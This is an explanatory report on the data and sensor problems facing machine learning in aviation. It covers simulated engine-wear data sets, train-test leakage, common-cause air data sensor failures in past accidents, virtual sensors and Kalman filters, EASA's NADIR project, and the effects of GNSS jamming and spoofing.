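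If a valve started to stick 30 flights before the repair, 70 of its 100 warning labels are wrong. If it started to stick 300 flights before, the data set omits the first 200 flights with symptoms. Leaving out the doubtful flights makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than daily operation, where a detector would have to judge those flights too.

Complete records of parts wearing out are rare, because airlines replace many parts before they fail. If mechanics remove a working pump after 4,000 hours, its record shows only that it would have lasted longer. A model that treats such removals as failures will learn the maintenance schedule instead of the rate of wear.

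### Simulated engines

Researchers who try to predict an engine's remaining useful life, the number of flights left before failure, therefore rely heavily on simulation. NASA's C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) computes the temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds of a large turbofan. *An Optimized and Safety-aware Maintenance Framework* (2022) describes the simulated engine as belonging to the 90,000-pound thrust class and able to operate from sea level to 40,000 feet. The C-MAPSS data set simulates wear through changes in the efficiency and airflow of engine components. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists 709 training engines in four groups. The data set contains only one snapshot of the sensors per flight.

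The newer N-CMAPSS contains complete flights. Its altitudes, speeds and throttle settings come from recordings made on commercial aircraft, while the engine's responses and its wear remain simulated. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, give the formula for abnormal damage after t flights, leaving out its offset and noise, as

D(t) = exp(a·tᵇ) − 1,

with a between 0.001 and 0.003 and b between 1.4 and 1.6. For a = 0.002 and b = 1.5, the damage is about 0.065 after 10 flights and 0.66 after 40, so it grows tenfold while the number of flights grows fourfold. A real part might instead crack suddenly or run for years with slight wear.

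According to *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026), the wear pattern in C-MAPSS is unrealistic, and engines in N-CMAPSS deteriorate too fast and never receive maintenance. A later dataset, made for a 2025 competition, includes simulated maintenance but has only a few examples.

Even results on the same simulated data are hard to compare. Cheng and Miao found that some studies of N-CMAPSS used every record and one kept only one in 1,000. If the records were one second apart, that would leave one reading every 17 minutes. Cheng and Miao also compared two neural networks, TSMixer and TCN, and found that which was more accurate depended on how much of each flight was used. On cruise data alone, TSMixer was more accurate, with a typical error of 3.46 flights against 3.89 for TCN. On complete flights, TCN was slightly more accurate,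 with 2.95 against 3.00.

There seems to be no public test of whether a model trained on these simulations can predict the remaining life of real airline engines. Researchers have mostly studied transfer between simulated fleets. *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction* (2023), for instance, transfers models between groups of N-CMAPSS engines that fly different types of route. The same simulator produces both groups, so the objection to using simulated runway images as test data also applies here.

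### Anomaly detection on airline flights

A detector that learns only from normal flights needs no examples of faults. Lin and colleagues tested five such detectors on recordings made between December 2021 and June 2026 on Airbus A320 and A321 and Boeing 777 and 787 aircraft. The data include 58,141 normal flights and 13,310 warning flights, and cover nine combinations of aircraft type and fault. The faults include leaking ducts and faulty valves.

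Lin and colleagues cut four segments from each flight, around the changes from taxi to take-off, take-off to climb, climb to cruise, and cruise to descent. Each detector learned to reproduce the segments of normal flights. Its average error in reproducing the measurements from a new flight was that flight's anomaly score. The researchers then ranked the test flights by score, went down the list until they had found 10 percent of the warning flights, and measured the precision at that point.

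The best detector reached an average precision of 23 percent, so more than three-quarters of the flights it flagged were normal. Warning flights make up about 18 percent of an average subset. If the test sets had a similar mix, the best detector did only slightly better than picking flights at random, which would have given a precision of about 18 percent. Lin and colleagues say precision was low because early symptoms are weak and normal flights vary widely.

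Classifiers that were also trained on labelled warning flights did much better. The best had an average precision of 60 percent, ranging from 29 percent for compressor faults on the 787 to 100 percent for one sensing-line fault on the A320. But the classifiers may score lower on faults in other aircraft, because of how the researchers divided the data.

### The same recording in training and test sets

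If developers cut each flight into 100 segments and randomly assign 80 percent of all segments to training, almost every test segment will have close neighbours from the same flight in the training set. A model can then score well by identifying the flight from its weather or a sensor's offset and giving the label it learned for that flight. This is a form of data leakage, in which information that would be unavailable in real use helps a model during testing.

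Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured how the method of dividing data between training and testing affects scores on drone radio signals. A classifier had to tell two drone models apart using four recordings of each. With segments of the recordings divided at random, it scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With whole recordings held out for testing, it scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

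Shulman also built artificial data with a known correct answer. Each segment had 20 features, only one of which differed between the two classes, and the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65 percent. The other features contained an offset specific to the recording. With eight recordings per class and offsets twice as large as the noise, a random split gave an accuracy of 99.5 percent, while holding out whole recordings gave 51.5 percent. Shulman explains that when there are fewer recordings than features, some combination of irrelevant features will nearly always separate the two classes by chance. The study is a preprint by one author and does not use flight-recorder data.

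Research on bearing vibration, which is closer to aircraft maintenance, has the same problem. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent under stricter splits. Part of that fall could be because holding out whole bearings leaves fewer of them for training. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. Performance still fell on bearings the model had not seen, and they attribute this drop to leakage.

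Lin and colleagues kept each flight whole, but they split the flights linked to each fault by time and trained on the earliest 70 percent. A classifier could therefore train on earlier flights of the same aircraft with the same developing fault. This would be impossible in service, because nobody can label those flights as warnings until the fault has occurred. Holding out all flights linked to a fault would be a fairer test. The detectors that trained only on normal flights had less to gain from the overlap in faults between training and test data, so it may account for part of the gap between 23 and 60 percent.

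Test data can also influence the choice of a model. Cheng and Miao report the lowest test error reached during each training run, so the test set determined which version of the model they scored. Their reported errors are therefore probably somewhat too low.

### Would larger shared data sets help?

Pooling data from many airlines would let researchers compare models on the same flights and train them on more aircraft and more examples of each fault. In Shulman's artificial data, the uncertainty of the stricter test shrank from about 13 percentage points either way with two recordings per class to 3 points with 32. Vieira and colleagues likewise found that the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive.

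A flight data set can have many records but few faults. Lin and colleagues' data set has 921 million time steps, about 20 times as many as NGAFID, an earlier public data set from small aircraft. But it covers only nine fault scenarios, all in air supply systems, while NGAFID covers 19. If every fault contributed its full 100 warning flights, Lin and colleagues' data set contains only about 130 separate faults.

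Airlines also have reasons not to share data. In *From the reconceptualisation of the safety event*, a doctoral thesis with two airline case studies, Toti (2024) reports that data protection and legal compliance made data difficult to collect. The data also came in different formats from separate business systems and had to be handled manually, which put their quality at risk. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that employees may lose trust if they see analysis of operational data as surveillance. Oza and Stephens propose keeping the data on each airline's own systems and running the analysis there, which avoids some of these problems.

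Anonymous data are also a problem because developers need to know which flights came from the same aircraft, so that they do not put flights from one aircraft in both the training and test sets. A random code for each aircraft would preserve this information without revealing the aircraft's identity, provided that the airline uses the same code throughout.

Labelling is harder to expand than storage. If an expert spent five minutes on each of the 71,451 flights in Lin and colleagues' data set, the work would take almost 6,000 hours, or more than three working years. NASA researchers are trying to reduce this work with active learning, in which an algorithm selects the flights whose labels would improve it most. Experts must still agree on what counts as a fault, and airlines with different limits would need common definitions before they could combine their labels.

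## What happens when several airspeed or angle sensors fail together?

False readings in recorded data distort what a model learns, and in flight they go straight to the autopilot, the flight-control computers and the pilots' displays. Airliners carry several sensors for each quantity to guard against this. The Airbus A320 family has three measurements of total pressure from its pitot probes, three of static pressure and three angle-of-attack vanes, as Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues describe in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (2024). Three sensors protect well against one failure, but if two fail in the same way, the computers may reject the only one that still works.

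### Voting among three sensors

Computers usually combine redundant readings by voting, often by taking the median, the middle value. If three probes give 249, 250 and 251 knots, the median is 250. If the third probe ices over and its reading drops to 90, the median changes by only 1 knot, to 249. The software can also compare each reading with the median and disconnect a sensor that differs too much for too long.

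Suppose instead that two probes ice over and both read 90 knots. The median is now 90, so the software rejects the correct reading of 250 and disconnects the working probe. The remaining two agree, so the comparison raises no further alarm. Two failures in opposite directions, say 90 and 310 knots, would have left the median at 250. Voting is therefore most vulnerable to faults that occur together and produce similar values.

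Lima Lopes and colleagues list several causes of simultaneous sensor faults. Supercooled water droplets can freeze on several probes at once, lightning can damage or even melt them, and mechanics may forget to remove the covers that protect pitot probes on the ground. Insects and volcanic ash can also block them. The same cause does not always produce the same pattern of false readings, and Lima Lopes and colleagues think engineers may not have identified all the causes.

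### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that two sensors fail is about

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that 1 percent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three together. This cause contributes 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, about 33 times as much as the independent failures. Engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction from 1 percent to 0.03 percent before the two contributions were equal.

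Adding more sensors of the same kind would not solve the problem. With five sensors, three must fail to outvote the rest, and the probability of three independent failures is about 10p³, or 1 in 100 billion. A shared cause that disables all five still adds a probability of 1 in a million. This comparison understates the relative importance of the shared cause, because independent failures often produce different false values and so may not outvote the working sensors.

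The 1 percent is an assumption. The real fraction depends on the conditions and will be much higher in a cloud of ice crystals or after an aircraft has been parked for months. *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter* (Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, 2024) cites a 2020 Airbus article on returning stored aircraft to service. Obstructed pitot probes caused 44 of the 55 cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off counted in that article.

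According to FlightGlobal, Airbus simulations have shown that two or three blocked pitot probes could give false speeds in the same range, which could make the flight path unstable after take-off. EASA said that this had not happened in service.

Air traffic controllers normally get an aircraft's altitude from its own transponder, so they cannot check it independently. EASA (2023) warns that if the transponder sends a false altitude, controllers may be unable to keep aircraft safely apart vertically, however many probes the aircraft has.

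### What a blocked pitot probe reports

A pitot probe has an opening at the front and a small drain hole for water. If ice blocks only the front, the pressure inside leaks away through the drain and the airspeed reading falls towards zero. If something blocks both, the probe traps the total pressure at that moment, and the airspeed reading then changes only with static pressure, and therefore with altitude.

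At low speeds, indicated airspeed V follows from the difference between total pressure pₜ and static pressure pₛ:

pₜ − pₛ = ½ρ₀V²,

where ρ₀ is the standard air density at sea level, 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. Take an aircraft indicating 250 knots, or 128.6 metres per second, at 10,000 feet. The pressure difference is about 10,130 pascals. The static pressure at that height in the standard atmosphere is 69,680 pascals, so the probe traps a total pressure of 79,810.

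The aircraft now climbs to 12,000 feet, where the static pressure is 64,440 pascals. The difference grows to 15,370 pascals, and the indicated speed becomes

V = √(2 × 15,370 / 1.225) ≈ 158.4 metres per second,

or about 308 knots. If the true airspeed has not changed, the correct reading would be about 242 knots, because the air is thinner. (The exact formula, which allows for the compression of the air, gives about 304 knots instead of 308.) If the aircraft descended to 8,000 feet instead, the blocked probe would show about 168 knots.

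Other blockages produce different patterns, which Janakiraman and colleagues summarise:

| What is blocked | Airspeed reading in a climb | Airspeed reading in a descent | Altitude reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-pressure openings | Rises | Falls | Correct |
| All static ports | Falls | Rises | Frozen |
| All total- and static-pressure openings | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

A frozen reading can go unnoticed for a long time in cruise, when speed and altitude hardly change. It becomes wrong only when the aircraft speeds up, slows down, climbs or descends.

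### What a model trained on healthy flights would infer

In recordings from working sensors, a rising airspeed reading means that the aircraft is flying faster through the air. Many airliners also accelerate to around 300 knots after passing 10,000 feet, so a false reading of 308 knots at 12,000 feet looks like part of an ordinary climb. A check on the permitted ranges of speed and altitude would accept this reading because it is an inlier, defined earlier as a false value inside the domain.

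A learned model that controls thrust and pitch to hold 250 knots would respond to a higher airspeed reading by reducing thrust or raising the nose. Neither would lower the reading, because the trapped pressure does not respond to the aircraft's real speed. Raising the nose might also make the aircraft climb, which would push the reading still higher. The model could keep slowing the aircraft towards a stall.

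Working angle-of-attack vanes would show that something was wrong. The angle between the wing and the air increases as an aircraft slows, so the model would receive a high airspeed reading and a high angle of attack. Recordings from flights with working sensors contain few such combinations outside tight turns and abrupt manoeuvres, and no examples of a blocked probe. The model might respond to the angle, the speed or both, and developers could not tell which from its accuracy on ordinary flights.

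When redundant sensors always agree in training, the data can't determine how much a model should rely on each one. A very simple model might estimate airspeed from three probes as w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃. While the probes agree, any weights that add up to 1 give the same estimate, and so the same error. The model could rely entirely on the first probe or give each probe a weight of one-third. If the first probe then drops from 250 to 90 knots while the other two correctly stay at 250, the estimate is off by 160 knots in the first case and about 53 in the second.

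Developers can add simulated faults to the training data, which should help a model handle those faults. But a model trained only on frozen readings may still miss a slow drift.

### What happened in service

None of the following accidents and incidents involved a learned model. Conventional software processed the sensor readings and pilots responded to them, so these events are evidence about sensor failure but do not show how a learned model would behave.

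Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic in June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes. The recorded airspeed on the captain's side fell from about 275 to 60 knots. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed and disconnected the autopilot. They also switched to a different control law, the set of rules for turning the pilots' inputs into movements of the control surfaces. This one lacked the usual protection against stalling. The French investigation authority, BEA, found that the false speeds lasted about a minute at most. During that time, the pilot flying raised the nose. The crew never recognised the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died.

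The software treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning returned, which made the stall harder to recognise. A faulty or extreme reading of one quantity can therefore cause software to discard a valid measurement of another.

Voting failed more directly on XL Airways Germany flight 888T. In November 2008 the crew were checking the Airbus A320 near Perpignan at the end of a lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed it without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them, froze during the flight and held both vanes at nearly the same angle. These two outvoted the third, which still worked. When the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the automatic stall protection, it did not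 activate. The stall warning sounded, but the crew lost control and all seven people on board died. BEA blamed both the frozen sensors and the decision to improvise the test at low altitude.

In November 2014 a similar fault had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The German investigators, BFU, traced the aircraft's descent to two vanes that had frozen at nearly the same angle. The angle at which the stall protection activates becomes smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and it eventually fell below the frozen value. The protection then pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was flying normally. The crew regained normal control after switching off an air data unit, which disabled the protection. Munro (2022), in *Airbus AoA*, puts the loss of height at about 4,000 feet and compares the incident with the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

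AVweb's *Airbus Pilots Warned Of Icing Problems* describes emergency orders that regulators issued after iced angle-of-attack sensors sent an Airbus A330 into a dive. A cone-shaped mount meant to protect the sensors from ice had made the icing worse.

The two 737 MAX accidents are different because one faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when it received a high angle of attack. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes at a time. On Lion Air 610, in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right, which Indonesian investigators traced to a calibration error during an earlier repair. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, in March 2019, the left reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right was about 15. Ethiopian investigators attributed this to an electrical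 defect, but American investigators thought a bird had probably struck the vane. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on both flights, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This check would have detected the false values in both accidents, but it would not detect two vanes frozen at the same angle, as on the XL Airways flight.

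Damage elsewhere on the aircraft can also cause working probes to give false readings. In May 2023 the radome, the nose cover that protects the weather radar, collapsed on an Air France Airbus A350 after take-off from Osaka. The crew received unreliable airspeed readings and returned safely. Air flows around the nose before it reaches the probes, and Lima Lopes and colleagues warn that a damaged radome can disturb this flow at several sensors in unpredictable ways. More heating or better probe covers would not prevent such an error.

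Even when the computers identify a faulty sensor, crews may not know which later warnings to trust. AAIB (2013), a bulletin from British accident investigators, describes an A321 crew who learned from their manual that an angle-of-attack fault might cause false stall warnings. They entered a holding pattern in clear weather to work out the implications.

### Virtual sensors based on physics

A virtual sensor computes airspeed or angle of attack from other measurements. If it does not use the pitot probes, a blockage of all three does not affect it, and a large residual (the difference between the measured and computed speeds) can reveal the fault.

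An aircraft's velocity over the ground equals its velocity through the air plus the wind. With a tailwind of 50 knots and a ground speed of 480, the airspeed is 430. Satellite navigation and inertial units supply the ground speed, but no sensor measures the wind independently. Engineers usually estimate it from the same air data they want to check. If the tailwind rises to 80 knots and the virtual sensor still assumes 50, its airspeed estimate will be 30 knots too high.

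A second relation uses lift. The lift on a wing is

L = (pₜ − pₛ) × S × C_L,

where S is the wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack and the position of the flaps. In the pitot example, the measured pressure difference rises from 10,130 to 15,370 pascals, or by 52 percent. If the angle of attack had not changed, lift would also rise by 52 percent and the accelerometers would register a strong upward acceleration. If they register nothing unusual, either the pressure or the angle must be wrong. The method needs accurate values of weight and C_L and a reliable angle of attack, so icing that affects the vanes as well as the probes would undermine it.

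Lima Lopes and colleagues found that most researchers prefer equations of motion without forces, because these equations need no model of the wing or engines. They can show that the airspeed is false, but they cannot easily distinguish a blocked pitot probe from a blocked static port.

Many virtual sensors use a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a quantity and corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Suppose it predicts 250 knots with a typical error of 2 knots, and the probe, with a typical error of 4, reads 254. The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction K of the difference:

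K = 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2.

The new estimate is 250 + 0.2 × 4 = 250.8 knots. Differences of about √(2² + 4²), or 4.5 knots, are normal here. A reading of 290 knots would differ by 40, almost nine times as much, and would clearly indicate a fault.

Slow errors are harder to detect. If the probe's error grows by 0.1 knots with every reading and K stays at 0.2, the difference between prediction and reading settles at 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 knots, far below the normal 4.5. After 100 readings the probe is wrong by 10 knots, and the estimate is wrong by almost as much. Designers can reduce this effect by lowering K or by having the filter estimate the sensor's error too.

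Turbulence causes a related problem because it changes airspeed much as some faults do. In *Air Data Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Lu, van Kampen and colleagues added the effects of turbulence to the equations of motion and tested their filter on real flight data. Some other filters in the review assume constant wind, and others allow only slow changes in wind. Lima Lopes and colleagues consider even those that allow slow changes too unreliable for detecting faults in turbulence or strong wind gradients.

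### Learned virtual sensors

A learned virtual sensor estimates the same quantities without explicit equations. Developers train it on fault-free flights to predict, for instance, the angle of attack from acceleration, attitude, speed from satellite navigation and the positions of the control surfaces. It can learn relations that are hard to write as equations, such as the effect of a particular flap setting at a particular speed.

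The inputs to a virtual sensor, which estimates a reading from other measurements, need careful selection. A model that predicts the first probe's airspeed from the other two will be extremely accurate when all three work, but useless if they freeze together, because it will predict the same false speed. Leaving out the other probes makes the model less accurate in normal flight but more useful when the probes fail together. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes an EU project called MIDAS that integrated virtual sensors for the airflow angles into a new air data system. Such a system has no vanes to freeze, but it is still exposed to faults in the measurements its estimates depend on.

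In *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis*, Lima Lopes presents a machine learning system developed with Airbus and the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS. It has two models for each sensor. The first, a collection of small decision trees, estimates the sensor's reading from measurements taken at the same moment. The second predicts how the reading will change, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that retains information from earlier readings. Lima Lopes trained the models on about 100 hours of flight-test data from a single-aisle airliner.

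The system combines the estimates according to their expected errors and compares the result with the sensor's reading. If it finds a fault, it stops relying on that sensor and continues with the estimates. Lima Lopes demonstrated this with simulated icing that made an angle-of-attack sensor less sensitive, but gave no detection probability or false-alarm rate.

While the sensors are healthy, the system uses conformal prediction to set its margins of error. In its basic form, this method collects the errors a model makes on healthy data outside its training set and chooses a margin that covers, say, 99 percent of them. New errors should stay within that margin 99 percent of the time if the new data resemble the old. At one check per second, 36 healthy readings per hour would still fall outside the margin. A practical alarm would have to use a wider margin or wait for several excessive errors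 in a row, which delays detection.

The gaps in airline recordings and simulated data described earlier also limit what such a system can learn. Test flights reach the extremes of the flight envelope but cover only a few aircraft and routes. Most of the learned methods that Lima Lopes and colleagues reviewed relied on simulated data.

### EASA's NADIR project

NADIR (New Air Data Monitoring) is a research project for EASA on air data faults that current checks miss. EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* lists a budget of €760,000 and an original contract period of November 2022 to November 2024. Airbus led the work with the Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) also took part. The agenda in EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis for air data systems* (2024) includes a joint presentation on possible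 solutions by speakers from TU Delft and DLR.

The project aimed to build a database of realistic faults from engineering failure analyses, incidents and airline flight data. The candidate methods included virtual sensors based on physical equations, methods based on data or signal processing, and combinations of these. EASA also considered control systems that could tolerate false air data. In a parallel project, Chernetsov and Laabs (2023) classified the kinds of wrong commands that faulty flight-control laws can produce, so that engineers could test an independent monitor of those commands.

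A new monitor must not raise alarms on a healthy aircraft. A false alarm could make the computers abandon good air data and switch to a control law with less protection, so the monitor would itself create a hazard. Goupil (2026), in *Robustness Cases*, therefore defines robustness as the absence of false alarms when there is no fault. This is narrower than the usual meaning of robustness, which also covers performance with faulty inputs. Goupil divides the fault-free tests into four groups:

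| Group | How engineers run it | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | Replay of recorded test flights | Angle of attack near or beyond the stall; sideslip, with air meeting the nose from one side; false spoiler positions; unusual air temperature and density |
| Manoeuvres | Airbus simulator | Stick fully back or fully forward for 10 seconds; small stick movements; gradual acceleration and deceleration |
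| Strong wind | Airbus simulator | Wind profiles based on certification guidance; gusts; four wind histories reconstructed from real events |
| Steady flight | One very long cruise | Slow divergence of the monitor, or an output stuck at its limit |

The false spoiler positions test whether a monitor mistakes a fault elsewhere for an air data fault. Spoilers are panels that reduce the wing's lift. If their recorded position is wrong, a virtual sensor that uses it may compute the wrong angle of attack.

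A monitor that checks an altimeter against satellite height could wrongly report a fault when the air is unusually warm or cold. An altimeter converts pressure to height with a standard model of the atmosphere. If the whole column of air below is 20°C warmer than the standard, an aircraft whose altimeter reads 30,000 feet is about 2,300 feet higher than that.

The wind tests are especially demanding because a change in wind can look like a sensor fault. In one case the wind changes by 90 knots in 190 seconds, or about 0.47 knots per second. When an aircraft with the trapped pitot probe climbs from 10,000 feet at 1,000 feet per minute, the probe's reading rises by about 31 knots in the first minute, or roughly 0.5 knots per second. A virtual sensor that relies on ground speed and assumes a steady wind would differ from the measured airspeed by almost the same amount in both cases. To distinguish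 them, it needs other evidence, such as whether the angle of attack falls as it would in a real increase in speed.

In the simulated gusts, a headwind or tailwind of 30 knots builds up in two seconds and is applied for five. A monitor could ignore gusts this short by waiting before it raises an alarm. The reconstructed events include 90 seconds of severe turbulence and a three- to four-second passage through cloud that injured cabin crew. Goupil acknowledges that the tests cannot cover every combination of weight, configuration, manoeuvre and weather.

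EASA scheduled an invitation-only event for 27 May 2026 to present NADIR's final results. As of early October 2026, no final report with detection or false-alarm figures appears to be public.

The TU Delft master's thesis *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* (Porcescu, 2026) describes a possible solution. It ran three sets of Kalman filters in parallel, one each for the captain's, first officer's and standby sensor channels, and took the median of their estimates. The tests used blockages, frozen signals and constant errors defined by Airbus, and later an Airbus simulator. Porcescu reports that the method recovered airspeed and angle of attack even when every physical sensor had a different fault. The public abstract does not mention NADIR or give error rates, and the full thesis is under embargo until March 2028.

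### A learned estimator or a Kalman filter?

There seems to be no public test of both methods on the same common-cause faults. Janakiraman and colleagues report one of the more detailed results for Kalman filters. They simulated a 600-second flight of a Cessna Citation, a small business jet, and ran two filters side by side. One was designed for an airspeed sensor that was healthy apart from noise, while the other also estimated an unknown error in the sensor's reading. An algorithm then calculated which filter fit the data better.

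Without noise, the method immediately identified a sudden error of 2 metres per second, but it took 30 seconds to flag a slowly growing error with a slope of 0.0065. If the slope is in metres per second per second, as the units elsewhere in the study suggest, the error had reached only about 0.2 metres per second (0.4 knots) by then, which makes the delay less worrying. A pitot probe with trapped air in a climb of 2,000 feet per minute would produce an error that grows about 75 times as fast.

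Frozen signals caused more trouble: the calculation that chose between the filters failed, and the corrected airspeed contained spikes. When the researchers added noise to the sudden error, the method produced many false alarms, and its output did not change when the fault began, but their summary table describes this result as perfect identification. The estimated airspeed stayed close to the true value, so the method was better at estimating speed than at deciding whether there was a fault.

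Learned estimators may also detect small errors. In their review, Lima Lopes and colleagues cite a study in which such models reportedly detected airspeed errors of 0.7 metres per second with few false alarms. The models continually adjust their estimates towards the measured speed. This improves accuracy, but it could also make the estimate drift with a slowly growing sensor error, as can happen with a Kalman filter. The reviewers doubt the results of another study because its training and validation data came from the same flights.

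Both methods have to trade missed faults against false alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds when measured and estimated airspeed differ by 10 knots. The trapped probe in the faster climb would trigger it in about 10 seconds. But NADIR's 90-knot wind change would also trigger it in about 21 seconds if the estimator assumed a constant wind, and delaying the alarm by a few seconds would not prevent this. A learned estimator might use the angle of attack and acceleration to distinguish the fault from the wind change if its training data included strong wind changes. A Kalman filter could do so with a good model of lift. One learned method in the review adjusts its alarm limits to the flight condition, which could reduce false alarms in rough air without making the monitor less sensitive in smooth cruise.

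The Kalman filter has its clearest advantage over a learned model in conditions outside the model's training range. The filter's equations of motion hold in a stall as well as in cruise, although its assumptions about wind and noise may fail. This advantage is smaller for filters that use lift, because engineers also fit the lift coefficients to data from particular conditions.

A learned estimator is not constrained by physical laws unless its designers build them in. Standard decision trees give a constant output for inputs beyond the last threshold they learned. If the highest angle of attack in training was 12 degrees, such a model will not estimate 16 degrees in a stall. A correct vane reading of 16 degrees would then differ from the estimate by at least 4 degrees, and the monitor could reject a working sensor just when the crew most needed it. Flight-test data reduce this risk because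 test pilots deliberately approach the stall.

Lima Lopes and colleagues favour learned methods and hybrids, which add learned corrections to physical equations. A hybrid could use the equations of motion everywhere and apply a learned correction to the lift estimate only where there are enough data. Goupil's four groups would be suitable for testing all three types of estimator for false alarms. Comparing how well the estimators detect faults would also require the project's fault scenarios, which do not appear to be public.

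## How do jamming and false satellite signals mislead a model?

Many virtual airspeed sensors rely on ground speed from satellite navigation, so they can detect blocked probes only while the satellite signals are reliable. Radio interference can affect every satellite receiver on an aircraft at once. It may leave the receivers without a position or cause them to compute a false one, which is harder for pilots and software to notice.

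### Lost signals and false positions

Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares the strength of satellite navigation signals to that of a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 kilometres away. A radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 200 kilometres from an aircraft is 100 times closer than the satellites, so its signal would arrive 10,000 times stronger if it transmitted at the same power. The satellite signal is weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise, and the receiver finds it only by searching for a known, repeating code.

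Jamming drowns out satellite signals with stronger ones, so the receiver loses them or measures them poorly. Crews usually notice this quickly. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position or time.

A receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. An error of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to every distance. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs four satellites. With a fifth it can check whether all the measurements fit a single position. This check exposes one faulty satellite, but a set of counterfeit signals that agree with one another can fit a false position perfectly.

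A lost signal normally reaches a model as a missing or invalid value, and developers can program a response, such as handing control back to the crew. This works only if no earlier software has filled the gap with the last known position. A spoofed position looks like any other, and if it falls inside the operational design domain (ODD), it is an inlier that a range check will accept.

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin from July, notes that crews have no specific cockpit alert to identify which kind of interference they are experiencing. Some side effects of jamming also resemble spoofing, and vice versa, so labels taken from pilots' reports may be wrong.

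### How one false position spreads

Suppose an airliner is descending through 10,000 feet over the sea, and spoofed signals place it 30 nautical miles away, over mountains 12,000 feet high. The aircraft symbol on the navigation display moves to the mountains. If the autopilot is following a route, it may turn the aircraft to correct an error that does not exist. EASA lists uncommanded turns and departures from air traffic clearances among the possible effects of spoofing.

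Many aircraft use satellite positions to correct the inertial unit's drift. Suppose the software closes 20 percent of the gap between the inertial and satellite positions at each update. After n updates, the error in the combined position is

30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) nautical miles,

or about 20 miles after five updates and 27 after ten. A well-designed filter would reject so large a jump. A false position that moves away slowly is more likely to pass, just as a slowly growing probe error can.

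The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the ground. In this example, the comparison shows a mountain 2,000 feet higher than the aircraft, so the system issues a pull-up warning. EASA reports that such false alarms have led some crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one could interfere with the response to a nearby aircraft. Hunt quotes a pilot as saying that crews sometimes switch off terrain alerts to silence false alarms. Switching them off also removes the protection against real mountains.

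Satellite signals also set clocks on board. A wrong time can disrupt fuel calculations and the flight management system, or cause the aircraft to discard text messages from controllers.

An aircraft misled by false satellite signals also broadcasts its false position through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), which transmits the aircraft's own estimate of its position to controllers and nearby aircraft. A traffic-avoidance model could therefore receive a false position from another aircraft even if its own aircraft's navigation worked perfectly.

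IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), written for members of the airline trade association, adds the loss of runway-overrun protection to the list. Interference could therefore affect one of the expected early uses of machine learning.

These effects can outlast the interference. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, a significant number of receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 240 nautical miles in 30 minutes. To keep these effects out of a model's operational design domain, developers therefore have to specify the state of the receiver as well as exclude the regions where interference occurs.

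### Inputs that only look independent

A model might receive the satellite position, the corrected inertial position, the ground speed, the wind, the height above terrain and the time. One false satellite signal can alter all six, so they are not independent sources of evidence.

In the earlier example, an aircraft has an airspeed of 430 knots, a tailwind of 50 and a ground speed of 480. If spoofed signals reduce the measured ground speed to 300, onboard software that calculates wind as ground speed minus airspeed gets a headwind of 130 knots. A model might check its inputs by adding wind and airspeed, but the check would miss the error. The result would be exactly 300 knots, because the software used the false ground speed to calculate the wind. The estimated time for the next 960 nautical miles would rise from 2 hours to 3.2, and a fuel-planning model might recommend an unnecessary diversion.

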